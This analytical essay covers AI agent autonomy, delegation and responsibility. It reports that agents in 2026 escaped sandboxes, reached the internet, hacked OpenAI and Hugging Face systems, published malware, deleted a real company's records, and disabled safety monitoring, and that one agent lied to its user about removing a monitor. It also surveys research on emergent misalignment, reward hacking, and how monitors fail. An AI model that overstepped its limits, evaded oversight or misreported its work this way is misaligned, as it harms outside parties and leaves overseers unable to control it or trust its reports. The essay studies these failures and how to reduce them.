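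In a well-known case from finance, MacKenzie and Millo found in 2003 that a formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders adopted it. The formula did not learn, but a learning system would have treated the altered prices as confirmation of the formula. AI agents also change the material that other agents work from. In 2026 an OpenAI agent published an improved way to train a small language model, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

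The lender can measure its own influence on defaults only by comparing groups of borrowers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats putting a model into use as an intervention, like giving patients a drug. The lender could charge some randomly chosen borrowers a rate that isn't based on the prediction and compare how often they default with how often the others do. It would still have to decide how to respond to the result. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues for continuous involvement by institutions instead of aiming for a stable point. The lender's case supports this because its stable point has the most defaults.

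### Learning that overturns earlier tests

Further training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on computer code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

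Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then writes like that author on every subject. Another is that training happens to alter weights that also control unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the first. Suppressing one pattern of internal activity throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the pattern to a model that had not had this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the pattern from the weight updates instead made almost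 no difference. This evidence comes from a single model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested. It also notes that the measured rates depend substantially on the choice of judge and threshold, so percentages from different papers are not comparable.

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic has released did anything as severe. The experiment shows what such tasks can do when they make up a much larger share of training than they do in real runs.

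A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Stored text can have a stronger effect. In the Hugging Face incident, agents left notes that other agents later read. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Rewriting a model's instructions can also weaken a skill, as it did in the test that moved from finance to biology.

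### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many cases in which agents treated a restriction as an obstacle to the task. An early case involved the OpenAI agent that published the training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission. Where earlier models had given up, the agent spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and submitted the result. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and later restored limited access.

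The most serious case began with tests of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI agents that should have been working alone and offline contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were mostly looking for answers to their test questions. They obtained some private data and company credentials from Hugging Face, and some agents made private test data public. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. It called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its largest training runs.

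OpenAI named four causes: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Of the 898 test questions, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the questions the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

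Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case Anthropic considers the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted some of its records. In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, it instead blamed the models' "biased reasoning", with which they explained away signs that the systems were real, and their "recklessness" in pursuing the task.

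The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In all these hacking tests, the models ran without some of the safeguards used in released products.

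Other cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around access restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a police department it might have information about a homicide. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

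In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. One agent was told not to post messages while searching the company's chat, and took this as a reason to suppress safety alerts. The other removed a monitor while copying a design from existing code, and denied it when the user asked. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating.

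### Over-persistence or misaligned aims?

The agents in these incidents may have had no aim beyond finishing the job and failed to stop when they should have, or they may have acquired aims that conflict with their developers' wishes, such as avoiding oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company has no satisfying explanation yet.

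Most of the evidence favours over-persistence. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. When its researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The OpenAI agents' efforts were concentrated on questions that no model had solved, as one would expect if they were stuck. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for OpenAI's earlier case, saying that the company had trained the model not to give up and the model applied this to the limits of its environment too. On that account, over-persistence is a form of goal misgeneralisation, because "keep trying" and "keep trying within the rules" would usually have led to the same behaviour in training.

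Some details don't fit this reading well. Mythos 5 carried on when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped working on their own questions and gathered access and credentials for the group. The agent that removed the monitor also lied about its work afterwards, which it didn't need to do to finish the job.

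The agents' written explanations of their reasons can't settle the matter. Anthropic regrets drawing strong conclusions in July about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. Experiments are more informative, and OpenAI plans paired tests of whether its models evade monitoring in particular or merely fail to see why monitoring matters. For example, researchers could give an agent the same loosely worded instruction in two settings, where it might justify removing a safety monitor in one and an ordinary component in the other. An over-persistent agent should remove both about equally often.

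Over-persistence is the better explanation for now, but it is not benign. An agent that will disable oversight whenever oversight gets in the way of a task is dangerous, even if avoiding oversight is not one of its goals. Its behaviour is easier to correct than that of an agent with such a goal, though, because it responds to clearer limits and to being given an acceptable way to stop without finishing the task.

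### Why autonomy and adaptation make each other worse

Longer unsupervised runs give a fault more time to do damage. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Runs may also go unchecked after they end. Anthropic found a case from January only in August, and Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of its cases months after they happened. At OpenAI, an agent left its first note for others on 12 May. One team noticed such activity in late May, but the alert that led investigators to its full extent came only on 19 July.

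Adaptation weakens the tests that might have caught the fault in advance. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1% after 3,000 tests. That result applies only to the version tested, so an agent that rewrites its notes every night would need another 3,000 tests after each rewrite to keep the same assurance.

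The two effects multiply. Let *c* be the number of changes to a system each month, *q* the share of changes that introduce a fault, *t* the number of days before someone notices, and *h* the harm a fault does per day. As long as faults are rare, the expected harm per month is

*H* = *c* × *q* × *t* × *h*

Adaptation raises *c*, and autonomy tends to raise *t*. A system that changes daily instead of monthly, and whose faults go unnoticed for ten days instead of one, does 300 times the expected harm. The formula exaggerates the danger of small changes, because a new line in a file of notes is less likely to cause a fault than a new set of weights. Either property is still easier to manage alone, because people can build trust in a fixed system over a long period, and a closely watched system can change often without much risk.

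The Hugging Face incident combined autonomy and adaptation. The agents worked for days without supervision, and their shared notes kept changing the information later agents had and the approaches they tried.

### What reduces these failures

Clearer instructions help keep agents from overstepping their task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts, since a false statement about the environment may lead a model to doubt that anything in it is real. It also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. Because it changed both together, the instructions may account for only part of the drop. New instructions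 can also be misread, as the ban on chat messages was.

Broader training is the natural remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it has some effect on persistence too. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that new training tasks explain the improvement. OpenAI reports that across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, its newer model GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. These results come from simulations, and Anthropic's models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation wasn't real, so the rates in real use could be quite different.

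Monitoring works whatever the cause, as long as it covers the whole run. OpenAI's long-running agent sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together evaded a control. A monitor that followed the entire run caught considerably more of these cases when OpenAI replayed them, and the ones it missed were minor. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

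Monitors can share an agent's mistakes. One Anthropic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning also treated the environment as simulated, and would have let the attack pass. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. Timing matters because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

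Changes in the system itself are easier to reverse. Anthropic could discard three days of training because it had kept the earlier weights, and an operator can undo changes to an agent's notes by saving a copy before each session. None of this would help the lender, whose model follows its instructions and predicts more accurately every year, so a monitor that looked for errors would find fewer over time.

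## When is it reasonable to hand a goal to a machine?

People could have prevented most of the failures in the previous section by keeping the decisions to themselves, but they would also have lost whatever the machine does better. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly between managers and employees. In their usual case, a principal has the authority to decide, while an agent knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different.

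### Authority and information

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Holmström with introducing the delegation problem in 1977. In this problem, a principal chooses which decisions to allow, and an agent picks its favourite among them. Holmström proved that, under simple assumptions, the best rule is to let the agent choose anything within a certain range. Spending caps for managers work this way. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that such a range is also best under more general conditions if the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough.

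Economists also distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, actual control over it. A manager who signs whatever a better-informed employee proposes has only formal authority, and so does a user who approves an agent's requests without reading them. Ball and Gao mention another reason to delegate, Aghion and Tirole's 1997 observation that people with discretion may put more effort into finding things out. This reason is weaker for software, because a developer can instruct an agent to investigate.

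A principal could also ask the agent for advice and then decide. But an agent with different aims has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who expects this will discount the advice, so some of the agent's information is lost. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

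### What a limit is worth

Suppose a company lets an agent order computing capacity for the next day. The right order is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 servers, which we write as a number θ from 0 to 1. Only the agent has access to θ, not the manager. But the agent always aims too high by an amount *b*, perhaps because its training punished shortages more than waste. The loss from an order *a* is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

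A manager who decides without the agent's information should order 50 servers, the middle of the range. The expected loss is then the average of (½ − θ)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the manager lets the agent decide, every order is off by *b*, and the loss is *b*².

The manager can also set a ceiling of 1 − *b*. The agent then orders θ + *b* whenever θ is below 1 − 2*b*, and orders the maximum on all other days. On those other days θ lies between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and the ceiling is exactly in the middle of that range, so it is the best single order for them. The expected cost is

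(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + ⅔*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

The first term covers the days when the agent does what it chooses, and the second covers the days when it reaches the ceiling. The table gives the costs for several values of *b*.

| Bias *b* | Manager decides alone | Free hand | Ceiling of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
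| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, the best choice is to delegate with a ceiling of 80 servers. Delegating without a ceiling is better than not delegating only if the bias is below about 0.29, but delegating with a ceiling is worthwhile up to 0.5. At that point the ceiling is 50 servers, which is what the manager would have ordered without delegating. Limits therefore let a company benefit from agents that it couldn't trust without them.

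### What the model leaves out

The manager in this example knows *b*. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is unrealistic for AI. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the expected cost of a free hand doubles to 0.080, which is hardly better than no delegation. The best ceiling falls from 80 servers to about 72 and lowers the cost to 0.044. This is a reduction of 0.036, compared with 0.011 when the manager knew the bias, so limits are worth more when the bias is uncertain.

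According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, if large errors are harmful enough, a manager should set the same ceiling for all agents, whatever their biases and however widely their preferences vary.

An agent's bias can also change when it learns. Suppose the manager sets a ceiling of 80 servers for an agent with a bias of 0.2, and an update then raises the bias to 0.4. The expected cost rises from 0.029 to 0.088, so the manager would now do better to ignore the agent. A company that updates an agent needs to reconsider the agent's limits, even if they worked well before.

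In a new market, the manager may not know how often demand is high or low. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who lacks this knowledge and wants to make the worst case as mild as possible. A fixed ceiling does not improve the worst case. With a bias of 0.2, the order can be wrong by 20 servers with or without one. The best rule always allows a low default order, forbids orders slightly above it, and sometimes allows larger orders within limits that vary at random. The gap keeps the agent at the default unless its preferred order is much larger. With a bias of 0.5, this rule reduces the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.17, but with a bias of 0.2 it makes almost no difference (0.039 instead of 0.040).

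An AI could also be hostile. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer doesn't know whether an AI that recommends medical treatment is helpful or hostile. A hostile AI can report the correct overall share of patients who need treatment but identify the wrong patients, so checking its claims against existing data is not enough. The designer can instead limit how many patients the AI affects. Suppose a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only one attribute, which separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, but an honest AI can also help at most 1%.

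Squared error also treats every mistake as one that the company can absorb and average out over time. The company can switch off surplus servers the next day, but it can't take back customer records that an agent has published. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn when to delegate by trial and error, but acknowledge that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. For actions that are hard to undo, it makes more sense to restrict the action before the first mistake.

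People may also delegate too much because they overestimate how closely an AI shares their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) proves, in a simple model, that such people sometimes delegate when they shouldn't and end up worse off.

### One task or every task

Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational for a person to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would agree with its ranking of any two actions. Delegating a particular kind of task requires a much weaker condition, that the agent does better on average than she would.

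In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would give her 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than it is worth to her, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut, or leaves it shut when he should open it, and Alice's average falls to 1.92. Bob's information raises her average by 0.33, but his different preferences lower it by 0.42, so she does slightly better by deciding for herself.

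The result also depends on the agent's reach, meaning the decisions and options available to it. In another example, Bob is no better informed than Alice and wants the same things, but he can open two valuable boxes that she can't, so she should delegate to him. Greater reach can also give an agent more ways to do harm. If a company gives a coding agent access to its payment system, the agent's good record at repairing code is weak evidence that it can be trusted with payments.

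### Should a machine leave its off switch alone?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a decision made by the machine. The machine can take an action that would be worth *U* to a person. Its objective is to benefit the person, but its estimate of *U* is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

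If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person prevents the bad outcome.

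But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, which is still better than acting if ε is below one third. If the machine assigns a 99% probability to the action being good, it should wait only if the person chooses wrongly less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

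The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. Suppose the person allows every good action but blocks only 13.6% of bad ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Waiting is then worth about 4.5, slightly more than acting at once. The machine has no reason to avoid asking a user who approves nearly everything, unless asking has some other downside, but the user gets little protection from bad actions.

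Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives. But a machine that is too uncertain will be ineffective, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that a machine with other ways to learn what people want might disable its off switch, learn more, and only then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

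A more serious limitation is that the game assumes a machine whose goal is already to benefit the person. The agents that got round restrictions in 2026 mostly seem to have been trying to finish a task, and an agent with only that goal would treat an off switch as another obstacle.

This off switch is valuable because the person in the game knows better than the machine whether she wants the action. Dessein found that a veto usually hurts the principal, but his principal knows less than the agent about the situation. A veto is therefore most useful for questions about what the principal wants. In the invoice example, the programmer should keep the decision about whose time zone to use, but she can leave the search for the fault to the agent.

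### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define such agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument has three main premises:

1. Risks to people increase as users give up more control to a system.
2. A system that is free to write and run any code could override human control, which makes some of the worst harms possible.
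3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.

They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that partly autonomous ones offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk increases with autonomy. They reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. For example, an inaccurate model with little autonomy may choose the wrong tool, while a more autonomous one can build a long series of actions on its first mistake. Their analysis shows how autonomy can make harm worse, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs. A reliable agent that works alone can still cause less harm than a poor one under supervision. The argument is therefore more convincing about how much damage an agent could do than about how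 much to expect.

The claim about overriding control depends on what counts as full autonomy. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in a way nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, without mentioning constraints. Read that way, Mitchell and colleagues oppose ordinary coding agents, including one that works inside a container and needs approval for its final change. If the definition of full autonomy also takes constraints into account, the premise is much stronger, but the conclusion rules out far fewer systems.

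The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents can become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy increases, and they don't show that these gains stop before full autonomy. They also discuss the hope that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) could help with climate change and hunger, but argue that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is reasonable, because a system could do most of the research on these problems without being able to override its limits.

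They also cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The incident supports human control, but it also shows that such control requires independent sources of information, which a user who sees only an agent's own report doesn't have.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable because the principal loses control, but they allow an exception for a system that is wholly contained in its effects, robustly aligned with what people want, and significantly limited in its capabilities. The July incident, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated escaped, suggests why containment alone is not enough. If it fails, alignment and limited capabilities still offer some protection.

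A program that plays a game inside a simulation could meet all three conditions, but an agent that runs a company's finances could not, because its job is to affect the outside world. The exception covers few of the complex goals that people would most like autonomous agents to pursue.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises a different objection. People would have to trust a fully autonomous agent with moral decisions, which current agents are very poorly equipped to make. The paper suggests that people may never choose to allow this. The objection could remain even if agents became highly reliable. An agent may predict accurately who will benefit from a scarce medicine, but someone still has to decide whether the sickest patients or those most likely to recover should get it first.

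### The case for allowing more

Withholding autonomy also has drawbacks. In the server example with a bias of 0.2, keeping the decision costs nearly three times as much as delegating it with a ceiling. Some tasks also leave no time to ask a person. A car that brakes automatically just before a crash can't wait for the driver's approval, so people have to control it through limits they set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention robots that could defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories. These examples support giving machines considerable autonomy, but they don't justify a system that nobody can stop.

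Anthropic, which opposes mandatory approval of every action, takes a similar position. In February 2026 it argued that it was too early to prescribe how people and agents should interact, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It also called for more monitoring after release and for training models to recognise when they are uncertain.

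This proposal fits most of what Mitchell and colleagues want, because a person who can intervene still has control. But Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from programming, where people can test the work before they use it. The company acknowledges that in some fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer who can't tell whether an agent has overlooked an important case won't know when to intervene. In such fields, a rule that requires a qualified person to review certain decisions may be worth the delay.

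The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a normal technology, and think institutions can limit its autonomy just as they have limited other technologies. On this view, a hospital, a bank and a software company can each set their own limits without first agreeing on how much autonomy machines should have in general. Regulators and insurers can demand stricter limits where mistakes are more serious. This fits the economic theory well, since the right limit depends on the task, how well the agent's aims match the principal's, and how much the principal knows.

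But institutions can adjust limits only if they find out about failures. The incidents of 2026 showed that this can take months, and by then a company may have released a newer model. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash before airlines had replaced the aircraft. The case for relying on institutions is therefore strongest for agents that change slowly and whose mistakes are easy to see. It is weaker for agents that companies update every few weeks, because an institution may still be setting limits for a version no longer in use.

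## Who is responsible for what a partly autonomous system does?

Even an agent with well-chosen limits will sometimes do harm, and someone will have to answer for it. Suppose a hospital buys a purchasing agent from a software company, which built it on another firm's language model. The finance director asks the agent to cut costs by 5%. The agent finds a contract for emergency oxygen that the hospital hasn't used in two years and puts it on a list of 60 proposed cancellations. A purchasing clerk approves the whole list. Three weeks later the main oxygen supply fails, no backup arrives, and a patient suffers brain damage.

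The agent had also adapted since the hospital bought it. It had recorded in its notes that nobody objected when it cancelled unused contracts. From this it developed a rule that nobody at the hospital or the software company had written, which was that disuse was enough reason to cancel.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

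1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use, so its maker and its user may have neither control nor foresight.
3. Nobody else could be responsible, and the machine itself can't be.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, no one is responsible.

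Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. His argument applies even when nobody is careless. People use learning machines because these machines find solutions that their makers didn't think of, and some unpredictability comes with that.

One reply to the second premise is that people choose to deploy the machine. The finance director couldn't foresee that the agent would cancel this contract, but could foresee that a cost-cutting agent with access to every contract might cancel an important one. We often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. For example, we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even if the driver couldn't avoid it by then, because the driver could have left the car at home.

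This reply works only for risks that people should have expected and could reasonably have reduced. Suppose the company had tested the agent thoroughly and the hospital had barred it from medical contracts, but an old filing error listed the oxygen under "welding supplies". Everyone might then have taken reasonable care, and the injury would look like an accident. A defender of Matthias can answer that a human buyer who noticed what the contract was for and cancelled it anyway would have been at fault, whereas the agent can do the same thing with nobody at fault. This seems to be the best case for a responsibility gap, but the gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described.

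The argument also assumes that if no individual had enough control, nobody is responsible. The company knew how the agent used its notes, the director knew what the hospital depended on, and the clerk could have stopped the cancellation. Together they had most of the control and foresight that each lacked alone. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats many such machines as collaborating with people, who remain responsible as supervisors or managers. This is difficult in practice because each person can blame the others.

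Assigning responsibility to a role avoids this. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high enough rank could accept responsibility for a machine in advance, as a condition of the job. The hospital could make the finance director answerable for everything the agent buys or cancels. Someone would then always be answerable, though agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty of anything.

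Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, imposing sanctions and judging what an action reveals about whoever did it. Some of these can continue when a machine is involved, and people can even direct some at the machine, by correcting it or taking it out of use. But correcting the agent's notes is unlikely to satisfy a family that wants someone to admit a wrong.

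Matthias and Tigard are partly talking about different things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility: blame for a wrong, the duty to explain oneself to others, the duty of officials to account to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. Sometimes nobody deserves blame. Institutions can't change that, but they can decide who must explain what happened, who must prevent a repetition and, as the law does, who must pay.

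### Meaningful human control

Designers can try to ensure in advance that someone can rightly be held responsible for what a system does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for this. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

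The purchasing agent fails the tracking condition. The hospital had a good reason to keep an unused oxygen contract, because patients might die without it, but the agent responded only to the reason to save money. The company could have tested for this before the sale by giving the agent two unused contracts, identical except that one was for printer paper and the other for emergency oxygen, and checking whether it treated them differently.

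The tracing condition probably fails too, because the engineers understood the agent, the director understood the hospital's contracts, and nobody understood both. Adaptation makes this worse, since someone who understood the agent in January may not understand it in June, after it has written five months of notes.

An unattended system could meet both conditions, since neither requires a person to approve each action. Requiring a click for every action doesn't guarantee that a system meets either one. The account is less helpful when the relevant people's reasons conflict. The director wants savings and the doctors want spare capacity, and a system can't fully respond to both. Somebody has to decide whose reasons take priority before anyone can test for tracking.

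### Blame for the nearest person

The clerk is the obvious person to blame, because the clerk's name is on the approval. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

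Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. Public accounts of both accidents heavily emphasized human error. Because these are case studies, they show how blame can shift to operators but not how often it does.

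In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. US accident investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but the design was also at fault because it relied on one person to stay alert for hours.

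When a car has no driver, attention goes to the company. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. Removing a nominal supervisor can therefore make responsibility clearer. The hospital's clerk had 60 items to approve and no information about what each contract was for. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who faced a far clearer danger, usually gave approval.

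### What agency law offers

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider those on disclosure, the scope of an agent's authority, loyalty and the use of subagents particularly relevant to AI. The hospital could draw useful questions from these rules. Did the director authorise the agent to cancel contracts, or only to find savings? Should the agent have disclosed that the oxygen was for emergencies? If it passed part of the job to a second agent, whose instructions did that agent follow?

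Agency law also protects outsiders. If a company leads a supplier to believe that someone can act for it, the company is usually bound by what that person does, even if it had privately forbidden the action. By analogy, a supplier that received a cancellation from the hospital's purchasing account could normally rely on it. US law on electronic transactions has a similar effect without treating software as a legal agent, because it allows programs to make contracts that no person has reviewed.

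In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents, such as unequal information, wide discretion and doubtful loyalty. He argues, however, that the usual solutions may not work. A company can offer an employee a bonus, monitor the work, and dismiss or sue the employee for disloyalty, but software has no salary to lose and no assets to pay damages from. It may also act too fast, on too large a scale and for reasons too obscure for ordinary monitoring. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and determine who is liable.

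The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a program cannot legally be an agent and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but an instrument owes no duties and so cannot commit a wrong. In 2020, Anat Lior proposed extending employers' liability to AI by analogy, which would require courts to decide what counts as careless behaviour by a program.

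It can also be unclear who the principal is, a problem that Raji and Bashir list among those identified in earlier research. The purchasing agent follows the director's request, the software company's standing instructions and habits that the model's developer trained into it. If these conflict, agency law does not readily settle whose agent it was.

Courts can reach sensible results without settling any of this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a passenger who had been misinformed by Air Canada's chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

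### Products that go on learning

Under the European Union's product liability rules, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The 1985 directive left unclear whether software counted as a product. It also let makers escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product into circulation, so they might not be liable for a system that became dangerous through later learning.

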